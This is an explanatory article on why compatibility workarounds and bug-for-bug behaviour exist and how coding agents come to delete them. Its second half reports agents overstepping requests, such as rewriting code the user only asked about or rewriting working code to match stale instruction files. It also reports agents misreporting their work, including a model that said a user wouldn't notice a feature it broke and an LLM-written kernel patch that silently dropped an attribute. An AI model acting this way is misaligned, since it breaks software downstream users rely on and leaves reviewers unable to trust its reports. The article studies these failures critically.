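# Removal of compatibility workarounds and bug-for-bug behaviour by coding agents

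## What compatibility workarounds are and why they look wrong

A compatibility workaround is code written to cope with a fault or peculiarity in other software or hardware. Browsers contain workarounds for broken websites, and operating system kernels contain workarounds for compilers that turn correct source code into wrong machine code. Bug-for-bug behaviour is faulty or odd behaviour that developers keep on purpose because other software relies on it. Old and widely used programs have plenty of both, and both look like mistakes to a reader who does not know the history. Coding agents (language models that read, edit and run code in a repository with little step-by-step direction) may not know it either, and can delete such code along with the real mistakes.

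The harm from a wrong deletion usually falls on a downstream user, meaning a person or program that depends on the code, usually from outside its repository. Downstream users depend on observable behaviour, which is anything they can detect, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Think Insights' *Hyrum's Law*, a short business explainer, lists ordering, timing, error text, default settings and formatting among the things people come to rely on without any promise. The documented contract is the behaviour that a project has committed to in its documentation, specification or types. A breaking change is a change after which code that used to work with the software no longer does. A developer can make a breaking change without violating the documented contract, because users may rely on behaviour the contract doesn't cover.

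### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, spent years changing libraries that a very large body of other code used, and found that even the simplest change caused failures in some distant system. His colleague Titus Winters named the resulting observation Hyrum's law, which holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract promises. Wright starts from the usual split between an interface (a car's steering wheel and pedals) and an implementation (the engine). Users are supposed to rely only on the interface, but they also get used to how fast a call returns or in what order results arrive, and they write code that assumes it. These habits create an implicit interface that nobody designed, and given enough users, it grows until it matches the implementation exactly.

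An old bug, like any other behaviour, becomes part of an interface when other programs depend on it. Suppose a date library returns 31 for the number of days in June. A payroll programmer notices that June salaries are wrong and subtracts one from the library's result. The payroll program is now correct only with the faulty library. If a maintainer later fixes the library to return 30, the payroll program will use 29. The payroll programmer never reported the bug, so the maintainer has no reason to expect trouble.

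Michael Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, points out that projects learn about such breakage easily because people complain, usually quickly. The problem he sees is that users can force a project to keep compatibility it never wanted to offer. Hyrum's law also doesn't specify how many users are "enough", and Wright himself notes that different users depend on different things. The law gives a reason to suspect that something depends on a particular odd line in a project, but no way to tell whether anything does.

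### Browser quirks

WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari and several Linux browsers, contains special cases that its developers call quirks. WebKit's *Quirks* documentation describes them as changes to the engine's behaviour that keep one or more websites from breaking. The causes of breakage it lists include a bug in the website, a site or JavaScript library written for one particular browser, a new browser feature that breaks an existing page, and the removal of an old feature. The same mechanism was called BrowserJS in the old Opera, and is called Site Interventions in Firefox and Site Mitigations in DuckDuckGo.

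One entry in WebKit's *UserAgentQuirks.cpp* sits in a function called `urlRequiresChromeBrowser` (the `_s` suffix only marks a piece of text):

```cpp
if (baseDomain == "typekit.net"_s || baseDomain == "typekit.com"_s)
    return true;
```

When the function returns true, WebKit sends that domain a user-agent string (the text that identifies a browser to a server) naming Google's Chrome. A careful reader could object that the engine misreports its identity, and that code supposed to treat all websites alike hardcodes one outside company's domains. The WebKit developers even warn against this kind of quirk in a comment, because a site that identifies the browser as Chrome may send JavaScript that WebKit cannot handle.

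Typekit supplies fonts to other people's websites, and according to a comment beside the entry, fonts on many sites need it to work with WebKit. Without the two lines, WebKit would identify itself accurately again and, unless Typekit has changed its servers since, the fonts would fail on pages all over the web. None of those pages has "typekit" in its address, so a user who sees the wrong font can report little more than the site he was on. The next entry covers a site that blocked its login page for WebKitGTK, the Linux version of the engine, and asked visitors to use Chrome or Internet Explorer. An older copy of the file, in Apple's published WebKit source, has an entry for Bank of America, whose site showed WebKitGTK users an unsupported-browser warning.

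Those entries come with a sentence of explanation, but the only explanation next to a quirk elsewhere in the WebKit source, `needsMillisecondResolutionForHighResTimeStamp`, is a bug number. The quirk makes a high-resolution clock coarser for certain hosts, which looks like a deliberate loss of precision.

WebKit's collection of workarounds has grown. Its *Quirks.cpp* file has 1,493 lines in Debian's package of WPE WebKit 2.38.6, a build of the engine for embedded devices, and 3,133 lines in version 2.50.5. Line count is a crude measure, since a reorganisation of the file could account for some of the increase, but it gives no sign that the web needs fewer workarounds than before.

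Individual quirks do get removed, though. The blog Otsukare (2023) describes a case in which the WebKit team contacted the owners of a broken site, and a quirk kept the site usable until the owners fixed their code. Safari's Web Inspector, the panel in which developers examine a page, has a switch that turns quirks off so that site owners can test their own fixes and browser engineers can check whether a quirk still has any effect.

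One workaround can also make another necessary. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, used to send browsers a stylesheet called KHTMLFixes, which compensated for faults in KHTML, the engine from which WebKit descends. *MediaWiki workaround* (2009) recounts that the stylesheet began to break pages once WebKit's developers had corrected the fault it was compensating for. A MediaWiki developer deleted the file, noting that it was more than five years old and that he could see no difference without it in Chrome or in Konqueror, the browser built on KHTML. Deleting the file fixed Wikipedia, but scores of other MediaWiki sites were never going to update, so WebKit added a special case for old MediaWiki installations. The documentation for WebKitGTK's *WebKit2Settings:enable-site-specific-quirks* setting, which is on by default, still uses this special case as its example.

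### The empty assembly statement in the Linux kernel

Compilers have bugs too, and working around them produces stranger-looking code. The Linux kernel is mostly C, with short passages of assembly language where C will not do. GCC, the compiler that most kernel builds use, offers a construct called `asm goto`, which lets a passage of assembly jump to a label in the C code around it. In October 2013 three developers traced a kernel crash to GCC, which was miscompiling certain uses of the construct. Ingo Molnar (2013), in *compiler/gcc4*, replaced the kernel's direct uses of `asm goto` on six processor architectures with a macro, a named piece of text that the compiler expands in place. For GCC 4.8.1 and earlier, the macro came down to two statements (`x` stands for whatever assembly the caller supplies):

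```c
asm goto(x); asm ("");
```

For later versions of GCC the macro expanded to the same thing without `asm ("")`.

That `asm ("")` inserts an empty passage of assembly. It adds no instruction to the program, so anyone tidying the code would want to remove it. But GCC does not look inside assembly passages, so even an empty one limits how the optimiser may rearrange the code on either side. Jakub Jelinek, a GCC developer, had suggested the trick. Without it, an affected compiler turns correct C source into a kernel that crashes. Removing it makes no noticeable difference with an unaffected compiler, so an edit that looks harmless on one machine can crash another.

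A version guard, which tests the compiler's version number, chose between the two forms. It served as a removal condition, a recorded fact that makes a workaround unnecessary. Molnar recorded that GCC 4.8.2 fixed the bug, so the guard switched the workaround off from that version on. The guard lasted four months. In February 2014, Steven Noonan (2014) reported in *compiler/gcc4* that when he shut down virtual machines on recent kernels, the host failed to clean up their memory. He was using GCC 4.8.2, which had the fix. Turning the workaround on for his compiler solved the problem, and he made it unconditional until somebody found the cause.

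It stayed that way until 2022, when Uros Bizjak removed what he called an "ancient workaround" in *compiler-gcc.h*. His reason was that GCC 4.8.2 had fixed the bug and the kernel by then required GCC 5.1 or newer. In February 2024 Sean Christopherson ran into wrong code again, and reported in the Linux kernel's *Kconfig* thread what was in effect a data corruption bug with GCC 11. GCC 11 was the first version to let `asm goto` produce output values, and at the usual optimisation level it could discard the whole assembly passage. Marking the passage `volatile` forced GCC to keep it, but GCC then generated bogus code around it.

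In *work around gcc bugs with 'asm goto' with outputs*, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, put the empty statement back. He said he did not know why it helped. He knew of two GCC bugs in the area, suspected that Christopherson had found a third, and wrote that the fix "feels a bit like voodoo programming and may only be hiding the issue". He limited it to `asm goto` with outputs, under a new macro name, but applied it to every version of GCC.

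Jelinek (2024), in *Kconfig*, by then had a proposed fix for the compiler and asked for a version guard in the kernel so that nobody would forget the workaround was there. Torvalds agreed, and in the Linux kernel's *update workarounds for gcc "asm goto" issue* commit he explained that he had left the guard out only because the cause had been unclear. The new guard was much more complex than the old one because GCC's developers had put the fix into several release lines. The Linux kernel configuration file switched the workaround on for all versions before GCC 11.5, for 12.x versions before 12.4, and for 13.x versions before 13.3.

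In July 2024 Mark Rutland showed, in a commit to the Linux kernel's *init/Kconfig*, that the empty statement did not always work. He wrote a small function that should return the hexadecimal value `0x900d` ("good") on success and `0xbad` on failure. GCC 13.2, with the workaround in place, dropped the assignment on the failure path, so the function returned whatever the register held. The kernel's own routine for reading a user program's memory had the same fault. When the read failed, his test function returned the faulting address instead of the value he had assigned. Rutland removed the workaround and disabled `asm goto` with outputs on the broken compilers.

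Between 2013 and 2024, kernel developers added the empty statement, widened it, deleted it, restored it, narrowed it and deleted it again. They gave a reason for each edit, and at least two of those reasons, for the 2013 guard and the 2022 removal, were sensible but did not hold up. Bizjak was right that the kernel no longer supported compilers with the bug named in the comment, but the statement had turned out to be useful against a different bug.

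### SimCity on Windows 95

Operating systems make allowances for particular programs. The best-known example is a story from Jon Ross, who wrote the Windows 3.x version of the city-building game SimCity. He told it to the software writer Joel Spolsky, who published it. PC Gamer quotes Spolsky's version, and an article carried on Slashdot repeats it with the caution that Spolsky gives it as he heard it. Ross worked on the game, not the operating system, so the Windows side of the story is second-hand at best.

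A program that needs memory asks the operating system for a block and frees it, or hands it back, when finished. Reading a block after freeing it is a bug, because the system may already have given the space to something else. Ross said he had accidentally left this bug in SimCity. It did no harm under Windows 3.x, because the freed memory stayed where it was, but in test versions of Windows 95 the game stopped working. Microsoft's programmers found the cause. According to Spolsky, they added code to Windows 95 that checks whether SimCity is running. If it is, the code switches the memory allocator into a mode that does not free memory right away.

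Microsoft's source for this is not public, so the following is only a sketch of what the story describes:

```c
if (program_is("SimCity"))
    allocator.delay_free = true;
```

A reviewer who met this in an operating system would object to nearly all of it. The allocator, which every program shares, now has a branch for one game. The branch deliberately makes memory use worse, and it hides a bug in someone else's code that they could fix themselves. Removing the branch would clean up the allocator but break a game that, by the Slashdot article's figure, sold more than five million copies. Owners have the game on disks at home, so a fixed version from the publisher would not reach them automatically, and they would see only that the game stopped working when they bought Windows 95.

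Microsoft certainly did this kind of thing, which makes the SimCity story plausible but does not confirm it. In *A Trip Down Memory Lane with EmulateHeap*, Microsoft employee Raymond Chen explains that later versions of Windows carry an intact chunk of the Windows 95 memory code and load it for any program that has the EmulateHeap compatibility fix switched on. By Windows 7 the company had a more general mechanism, the Fault Tolerant Heap, which tries to detect common memory errors in a program and compensate for them. For example, it tolerates a program that reads memory soon after freeing it. Chen hoped that, because of this mechanism, the next version of Windows would not have to carry a copy of the Windows 7 memory manager as well.

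### memcpy and the Flash player

In the fourth case the old behaviour had no special code behind it at all until after somebody had changed it. The C function `memcpy` copies a block of bytes from one place in memory to another. Its manual page attaches a condition: the two areas should not overlap. For areas that do, there is a separate function, `memmove`, which copies in whichever direction is safe. For years, on ordinary Linux PCs, `memcpy` copied from the lowest address upwards, and with that order a block can slide down over part of itself without damage. A small example shows why the direction matters:

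```c
char b[] = "abcdef";
memcpy(b, b + 2, 4);   /* slide "cdef" down two places */
```

Copying upwards puts "cdef" at the start of `b`, as the programmer meant. Copying downwards overwrites "d" and "c" with "f" and "e" before reading them, so the start of `b` becomes "efef".

In 2010 the developers of glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, added a version of `memcpy` that was tuned for certain Intel processors and copied backwards. That September a Fedora user, JCHuynh (2010), reported in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website* that a music site that played through Adobe's Flash plug-in sounded terrible on the forthcoming Fedora 14, though it had worked on Fedora 13. Finding the cause took more than five weeks. People suspected the sound card driver, the kernel and the sound server. Linus Torvalds, who had the same problem on his own machine, suspected a bad sample-rate conversion. At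 the end of October Michael Young swapped library versions one at a time and traced the change to a single glibc build. A week later Sitsofe Wheeler ran Flash under Valgrind, a tool that watches how a program uses memory, and found that Flash was calling `memcpy` on overlapping areas.

In the trace, Flash was copying 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes below the source, so the last 256 bytes of the destination were also the first 256 bytes of the source. A copy that runs from the top down overwrites those 256 bytes before reading them, so the first fifth of the resulting buffer repeats the last fifth. The distortion went away under Valgrind, and the trace shows Valgrind's own replacement for `memcpy` handling the call. A small test might also have missed the problem. Torvalds later pointed out that glibc's new code handled copies of under 80 bytes safely because it loaded all the data before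 storing any.

Flash clearly violated the documented contract, and glibc complied with it. Andreas Schwab, who maintained glibc for Fedora, answered the report with "Tell adobe". Torvalds replied that bugs happen, that nobody finds a bug that never shows, and that he had yet to hear what users gained from the change. Jelinek answered that the new routine was faster. Torvalds timed it against a simple upward copy of his own on blocks of 1,280 bytes. His version was slightly faster when the data was already in the processor's cache. When it was not, his version won six runs of ten, but the results were so noisy that he drew no conclusion from them. Two cases on one computer settle little about `memcpy` in general, but they weaken the claim that users gained speed in exchange for the breakage. In the Fedora ticket *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, a contributor granted that the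 glibc developers were "technically 100% correct" but observed that this did not help anyone who wanted to use Flash.

Flash was not the only program affected. LWN's November 2010 news item *Glibc change exposing bugs* predicted more trouble until every project with sloppy calls had fixed them. Torvalds then filed a bug against glibc itself, adding that other applications had failed in the same way and that he had once made the same mistake in Git, the version-control program he wrote (Sourceware, 2011).

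The repair came from glibc's lead developer, who had no sympathy for the offending programs. Ulrich Drepper, in *Comment 15 for bug 727064*, wrote that code by people who should never have touched a keyboard could not be allowed to hold back a correct implementation, and then proposed a way to keep that code running. The method is symbol versioning. A shared library can export several functions under one name, each with a version label, and every compiled program records the label it was built against. When the program starts, the system's loader matches name and label together. Existing programs asked for `memcpy` with the label `GLIBC_2.2.5`, so glibc could go on giving them a safe copy and reserve the fast one for programs built against a new label, `GLIBC_2.14`. H.J. Lu (2011) wrote the patch, and, following a suggestion in the discussion at Sourceware, he simply bound the old label to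 `memmove`. A later version of the glibc source does it in one line:

```c
compat_symbol (libc, __memmove_sse2_unaligned, memcpy, GLIBC_2_2_5);
```

The line that exports a `memmove` routine under the name `memcpy` is a compatibility shim, a small layer that keeps an old interface working after the code beneath it has changed. It looks like a mistake because the names don't match and because it supports overlapping memory areas, which the manual rules out for `memcpy`. If someone "fixes" it by binding the old symbol to the ordinary `memcpy`, every old program that the shim protected will be exposed to that routine's backward copying.

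Torvalds thought this was only a partial solution. It protected programs that were already compiled, but recompiling the same faulty source gave a program the new label and exposed it to the new risk. Drepper's side replied that anyone who rebuilds a program without retesting it is acting irresponsibly. Torvalds answered that glibc chose its copying routine according to the processor, so a developer might test one routine while his users ran another.

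The episode supplied two more instances of Hyrum's law, neither involving overlapping memory. In June 2011, Jelinek (2011) reported in *Valgrind memcpy/memmove redirection stopped working in glibc 2.14/x86_64* that Valgrind, the tool that had found the cause of the original problem, could no longer intercept `memcpy`. Valgrind had depended on how glibc exported the function, and the repair had changed that. Two years later, Tudor Bosman added a comment to the glibc bug about a program of his that broke no rule but relied on timing. It read and wrote large files through memory and had told the kernel that it would go through them in order. Copying backward made that hint ineffective, so the program ran much slower on machines with the newer processor feature.

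### Where the reasons lie

In each of these cases, the code's own file can record the reason for the workaround, but the fact that makes the reason true lies outside that file, and usually outside the repository. The `compat_symbol` line is there because of Adobe's sound code, which was never in the glibc repository and which Adobe did not publish. Whether the Typekit entry is needed depends on what a font company's servers do today. The empty assembly statement depended on another project's release history, and SimCity's special treatment depended on a game on other people's computers. Such facts can also change without any edit to the code, as happened when the website fixed its own bug. This makes it hard to follow Chesterton's fence, the rule that you should not remove a thing until you know why somebody put it there.

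How much of the reason for a workaround is recorded inside the project varies a great deal. WebKit explains its font entry in a sentence but gives only a number for its clock entry. A developer who wanted to know what glibc's two `memcpy` labels meant had to ask on the project's mailing list (Sourceware, 2015). He had worked out most of the answer himself, and he also asked whether it was documented anywhere.

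The kernel's macro is the more awkward case because it did have a comment. By 2022 the comment linked to the original GCC bug and credited Jelinek with the trick, but it didn't mention the virtual machines that failed to release their memory on a compiler with the fix. Noonan had recorded that in his commit message eight years earlier. Someone who read only the comment would have had good reason to delete the code.

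## How a coding agent comes to remove them

People rarely ask a coding agent to delete a workaround. The agent is doing some other task, such as fixing a bug or moving a function, when it comes across code that looks odd. It may take the code for a mistake and correct it, or take it for clutter and remove it. It may also drop the workaround without considering it while converting code to a new interface or rewriting the whole program.

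### A date that moves back a day

Suppose a booking site has a JavaScript function that turns text such as "2026-03-01" into a date:

```js
function parseDay(s) {
  return new Date(s.replace(/-/g, "/"));
}
```

A developer asks an agent to make the function handle empty text. He doesn't mention the slashes, because he has forgotten why they are there or never knew. The agent opens the file and finds that the function replaces every hyphen with a slash before building the date. This looks pointless, because the hyphenated form is standard and ordinary JavaScript code passes it to `Date` unchanged. The agent therefore shortens the line to `new Date(s)` in the same edit that adds the check for empty text. It runs the tests in its sandbox, an isolated copy of the project on a server whose time zone is UTC. The tests pass, and the agent reports that it has added the check and simplified the parsing.

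The two versions mean different things. ECMAScript, the specification that defines JavaScript, treats a date with hyphens and no time of day as midnight UTC. The form with slashes falls outside the format in the specification, so each browser may interpret it in its own way, and in practice browsers take it as midnight in the user's time zone. For "2026-03-01" the results, in the user's local time, are:

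| User's time zone | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 00:00 on 1 March | 19:00 on 28 February |
| UTC | 00:00 on 1 March | 00:00 on 1 March |
| Berlin | 00:00 on 1 March | 01:00 on 1 March |

A guest in New York who books for 1 March now sees 28 February. The two versions give the same date on the test server, and a developer in Berlin who tries the page by hand also sees the right day.

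The slashes may originally have had nothing to do with time zones. Older versions of Safari returned an invalid date for some strings with hyphens that other browsers accepted, such as "2026-03-01 10:00:00", and programmers commonly replaced the hyphens with slashes to avoid this. (The specified format has a "T" between the date and the time, so Safari's behaviour was arguably correct, as glibc's was with `memcpy`.) An agent might recognise the Safari workaround, establish that the site no longer supports those versions, and remove the replacement for a good reason. The New York booking would still move to the wrong day, because the replacement, like the kernel's empty assembly statement, also had a second effect that nobody documented.

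An agent may leave such a change out of its final report, or mention it only when the developer asks. In an online discussion, a programmer reported that a Claude model broke a working feature while helping to fix some failing tests. The model then said that it had narrowed the behaviour for simplicity, and that the programmer wouldn't have noticed because the failing tests didn't cover it. This is one user's account, with no code for others to check, and a model's explanation of its own edit is poor evidence of what caused it.

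### Correcting code that was right

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured how much correct code models rewrite when they repair a small fault. They took 400 short Python functions with known correct solutions and planted one or two faults in each, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Half of these smallest repairs changed a single token (one word or symbol of code), and none changed more than two lines. One function needed only a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that validated the input, converted types and resampled a curve. The one-line correction and GPT-5.4's repair passed the same five tests.

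Wrong slice bounds, which select the wrong part of a list, led to the largest rewrites, although models repaired 87% of these faults. Zhu and colleagues think that a one-token fault can look like a sign of missing checks or unsafe indexing, so the model treats the existing code as suspect. They infer this from the size and location of the edits. Their functions averaged about ten lines and were not chosen for containing workarounds, so the experiment shows that models rewrite sound code around a fault but did not directly test whether they remove workarounds. A similar rewrite of `parseDay` could still easily remove its handling of slashes.

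Instructions and training can both reduce unnecessary editing. When researchers asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average amount of excess editing fell by about a third, and the models fixed slightly more of the functions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, taught one model to make smaller edits, even on kinds of fault it had not seen in training.

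It isn't clear why coding agents tend to remove workarounds. Two explanations sound plausible, but both are conjecture. Models may drift towards the code they have read most often, such as `new Date(s)`, and away from rarer forms, such as the version that puts slashes in the date string. Training that rewards models for passing tests may also contribute, because it doesn't penalize them for deleting a line that no test covers.

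An agent may also change code to match a document. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 40 projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, conflicted with the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the original tests, 17 of the 20 rewritten projects failed them. In one project, the agent followed the file and replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with text constants, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. Anthropic's Claude Code never rewrote existing code in the experiment, and Codex CLI stopped doing so when the researchers added one sentence meant to make agents follow the code.

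Workarounds are vulnerable to this kind of correction because they often conflict with the documentation, as glibc's old `memcpy` label does. But a manual page is a weaker prompt than a file addressed to the agent, so the 20 runs don't show how often an agent would "fix" glibc.

### Tidying beyond the request

In the second route, the agent removes the line to make the code neater, not because it judges the line's behaviour to be wrong. The best measurements of unrequested edits in whole projects come from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*. They collected 7,660 patches in which GitHub's Copilot CLI, running 18 models, had solved the task. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

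On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. For most of these blocks, an LLM then wrote short scripts to call the changed code with and without the block. In 89% of the cases checked, the block changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on a nearby input or by hiding one, so a reviewer can't skip these blocks.

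Agents did no worse than developers on the basic measure, by which nearly 14% of the code blocks in developers' own patches were unneeded. On a stricter measure, which also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers. Developers were bound to do well on the stricter measure because their own patches set the standard. Neither figure measures how often workarounds were lost, because a block may add, change or delete code and the researchers did not ask what the old lines had been for.

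Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code blocks to the steps in which the agent wrote the fix and only 4% to debugging steps, so cleaning up after debugging would remove few of them. They also asked the models to justify every block of the finished patch and drop any they could not justify, which caught about a third of the unneeded code. This check can miss unneeded edits because an agent that has just simplified `parseDay` can give a plausible reason for the change.

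Another clean-up method reverted each block of a patch if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed without it. This broke about one patch in nine. Most of the code it wrongly removed produced behaviour that none of those tests exercised. Many workarounds also produce behaviour that no test exercises.

Sometimes an agent removes a workaround when a developer has only asked about it. A developer who asks "why does this swap hyphens for slashes?" is trying to follow Chesterton's fence by learning the reason for the code before changing it, but the agent may respond by removing the swap. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts this sort of response as overstepping. An agent asked why some code is slow should explain the cause, and if it rewrites the code instead, it makes a decision that belonged to the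 developer.

### Losing a line in a move

An agent can lose a workaround without considering whether it is needed. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to move a function to another file and update whatever depended on it, a task that should leave the function's contents unchanged. They ran GPT-5 in smolagents and OpenHands, two open-source frameworks that let a model read files, edit them and run commands. When the destination was a new file, the function's contents changed in 62% of moves with smolagents and 76% with OpenHands. They counted any difference, including a reworded description at the top of the function, so many of the changes must have been harmless. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

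The agents often didn't look at the code that relied on the function. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move `null_stemmer`, a function in a text-summarising library. Five files were relevant to the move, but the agent had read only two of them when it started editing.

An agent probably removes workarounds because it writes the function out again, where a person would cut and paste it. An experiment by Do and colleagues supports this. Across all the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents changed function text that it should have left alone in 11.9% of cases. Written rules about staying within the task barely changed that figure, but combining the rules with tools that confined each edit to a narrow target reduced it to 0.3%. The improvement was much smaller in OpenHands (from 16.9% to 10.7%), where the agent could still fall back on its general file editor.

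This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that one instruction to preserve code cut excess editing by a third. The tasks and models differ, which could explain the discrepancy. Such an instruction may also restrain a model from improving code but do less to stop it from copying code inaccurately.

### The lost attribute in Linux 6.15

Converting code to a new interface is riskier than moving it, because the text has to change and a copying tool can't help. Public, checkable accounts of an agent deleting a real compatibility workaround are hard to find. A well-documented conversion in the Linux kernel lost `__read_mostly`, but this is a performance hint, not a compatibility workaround, and no program needed it to work correctly.

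In March 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, submitted a patch to the kernel's tracing code, which records events inside a running system. An LLM had written the whole patch, including its description. The tracing code looked events up in a hash table, a structure for finding entries quickly, that its developers had built by hand. The patch switched the code to the kernel's standard hash-table interface, and one line changed like this:

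```c
/* before */
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;

/* after */
static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The attribute at the end of the old line puts the table in a part of memory reserved for data that the kernel often reads and rarely changes. Processors fetch memory in small blocks called cache lines, and data becomes slower to read if it shares a block with something that another processor keeps changing. The standard macro on the new line has no obvious place for the attribute. The kernel has a variant, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, that would have kept the attribute, but the LLM didn't use it.

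The patch description mentions the simpler code and the renamed size constant but not the attribute (Levin 2025, *tracing*). When the patch conflicted with another change, Steven Rostedt, who maintains the tracing code, called it "mostly a clean up" and asked Levin to adapt it (Rostedt 2025, *tracing*). The patch later went into the kernel.

That June, Levin presented the patch at a conference as a good example of what LLMs can do. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) recounts the details that pleased him. The new interface takes the table's size as a power of two, and the LLM had correctly changed 128 to 7. It had also removed a calculation that the new interface made unnecessary. But it also dropped the one thing on the old line that the new interface didn't require.

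The same day, adobriyan, a reader of Corbet's article on LWN, a Linux news site, noticed the missing attribute. adobriyan told Levin to restore it with the variant macro, and argued that whether the table should have the attribute was a separate matter from converting the table. Another commenter, comex, called the removal a subtle but not major mistake that a person would have been less likely to make. Removing the attribute might even be an improvement, comex wrote, because the kernel's guidance is to use it only for tightly packed data, and this table is large and sparse. But if the removal had been intentional, the commit message would have mentioned it.

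Rostedt, replying under his LWN user name, nevets (2025), in *ReviewGPT*, wrote that he had missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have removed the attribute without saying so. He thought the attribute could probably go, since the speed of trace output isn't critical, but that its removal belonged in a separate patch. Levin answered that he had missed it too, although he had written the standard hash-table code and had felt comfortable sending the patch for that reason. He thought the commenters were making too much of a minor issue. Rostedt agreed that the attribute was "a red herring", but was bothered that the patch's origin had not been disclosed. Kernel developers who submit changes made by a script normally say so, and he would have looked harder at this patch if he had known.

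An older patch complicates comex's comparison with a person. In October 2012, long before LLMs could have written it, Levin proposed the same conversion in *tracing output* (Levin 2012). He dropped `__read_mostly` from the same line without mentioning it, and Rostedt approved the patch within 40 minutes. The kernel evidently never took that version, because the old line was still there in 2025. So Levin had once done what Rostedt later assumed he would not do. The replacement line is identical in the two patches. The LLM may have learned it from the 2012 patch, or it may simply be the obvious way to write the line, but nobody has shown which.

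The 2012 patch weakens the claim that this error was peculiar to machines. It doesn't answer Rostedt's complaint, though, because he had used what he knew of Levin's habits to decide how closely to read his patch. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) says this case was partly responsible for that summer's argument among kernel developers about labelling LLM-written patches. Rostedt suggested that labels could help people find patterns in the bugs that a particular tool introduces.

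If the last word on the old line had been a workaround for a compiler fault, a reviewer could not have learned this from the patch description. The kernel would have lost a safeguard through a change its maintainer regarded as a clean-up.

### Full rewrites

When an agent rewrites a whole program, often in another language, every workaround disappears unless the agent writes it again. The kernel's reviewers could compare a deleted line with the line that replaced it, but reviewers of a rewrite have two whole programs whose lines don't match up. The project's history also becomes harder to use, because explanations like Noonan's note about virtual machines are attached to lines that the new program doesn't have.

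Copying every odd line into the new version would also be wrong. The payroll program that subtracts one from the length of June needs the subtraction only while it uses the faulty date library. A version in another language will probably use a different library, and copying the subtraction would then give June 29 days. To keep the salary correct, the agent has to know what the subtraction was for.

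There is little direct evidence on this route. Levin told his audience that the kernel team responsible for CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws, had used LLMs to rewrite its shell scripts in Rust, a language the team did not know very well. As Corbet reports it, the new scripts were far more efficient and easier to maintain, and the LLMs added documentation and tests. This doesn't show whether the new scripts reproduce the oddities of the old ones, and tests written along with a rewrite may only record what the new program does.

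A commenter on that article, farnz, suggested a better check for rewrites in general, which is to run both programs on many generated inputs and look at every difference in what they do. This is a form of differential testing. A person still has to decide which differences matter. The check would also miss the difference in how the two versions of `parseDay` handle "2026-03-01" if both ran on the UTC server.

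## The case for keeping odd code until its reason is known

The most cautious view is that an agent should leave alone any line it can't explain until somebody knows why it is there. People who hold this view can still believe that most odd code is useless, because their argument is about whom a wrong guess harms and how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Chesterton's fence

The image of the fence comes from *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays by the English writer G.K. Chesterton in defence of the Catholic Church. In the passage, quoted in The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing*, two reformers come to a fence across a road. One sees no use in it and wants to clear it away. The other, whom Chesterton calls the more intelligent, refuses and tells him to go away and think. If the first man can come back and explain its use, the second says, "I may allow you to destroy it."

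Chesterton therefore permits removal only if the person who wants it can say what the fence was for. Looking for a use and finding none doesn't meet this condition, because the first reformer had already done that. The word "may" also leaves room for refusal. Once both men know the purpose, they can discuss whether it still matters.

*Chesterton's fence*, a blog post by the company Brief, treats the passage as a claim about the burden of proof. When a person can't see the purpose of something, that is evidence about the person's knowledge before it is evidence about the thing. Brief sells software for recording decisions, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point is sound. It applies especially to workarounds, because the reasons for them usually lie outside the repository. An agent reading `parseDay` would have found no purpose for the slashes whether or not anybody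 needed them, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that they were useless.

### The Linux kernel's rule against regressions

Linux kernel developers call "We don't cause regressions" the first rule of kernel development, and it puts a similar burden on whoever makes a change. *Reporting regressions*, part of the kernel's documentation, defines a regression as a case in which an application or practical use that ran fine on one kernel works worse, or not at all, on a newer kernel built with a similar configuration. A Wi-Fi driver that becomes much slower counts as a regression. The rule covers only what the kernel offers to the programs that run on it, so developers can still change its internal interfaces, even when this breaks drivers that outsiders maintain.

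The developers whose change caused a regression have to fix it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* gives them two or three days for a severe case and about two weeks for most others. It recommends reverting the change, which is often the quickest and least dangerous fix. Developers can almost never avoid fixing a regression by telling the user to update another program, which is what "Tell adobe" amounted to in the `memcpy` dispute.

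Even in a project this strict, users do some of the work of tracing a bad change. Many faults appear only with hardware, firmware or software that the developers don't have, so the person who reports a fault often has to find the change that caused it. This is done by bisection, which means testing a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, and repeating this until a single change remains.

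Developers whose changes break a program often reply that the program was relying on a bug. Torvalds has rejected this defence for years. In a 2018 message reproduced by Leemhuis (2026) in *docs*, he argued that the old kernel worked as far as the user was concerned, perhaps because the user had taken the bug into account. The payroll program that subtracts a day from June works because it takes a bug into account in this way. In a 2023 message now in the Linux kernel documentation, Torvalds wrote that "once user space depends on kernel bugs, they become features pretty much by definition".

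Torvalds has applied this to changes that contained no mistake. Just before a release in 2019, he reverted a commit that improved how the kernel read and wrote data, because the new pattern of reads and writes exposed an old bug in an unrelated part of the kernel and one user's upgrade failed. He expected to bring the improvement back once developers had agreed on how to deal with the old bug.

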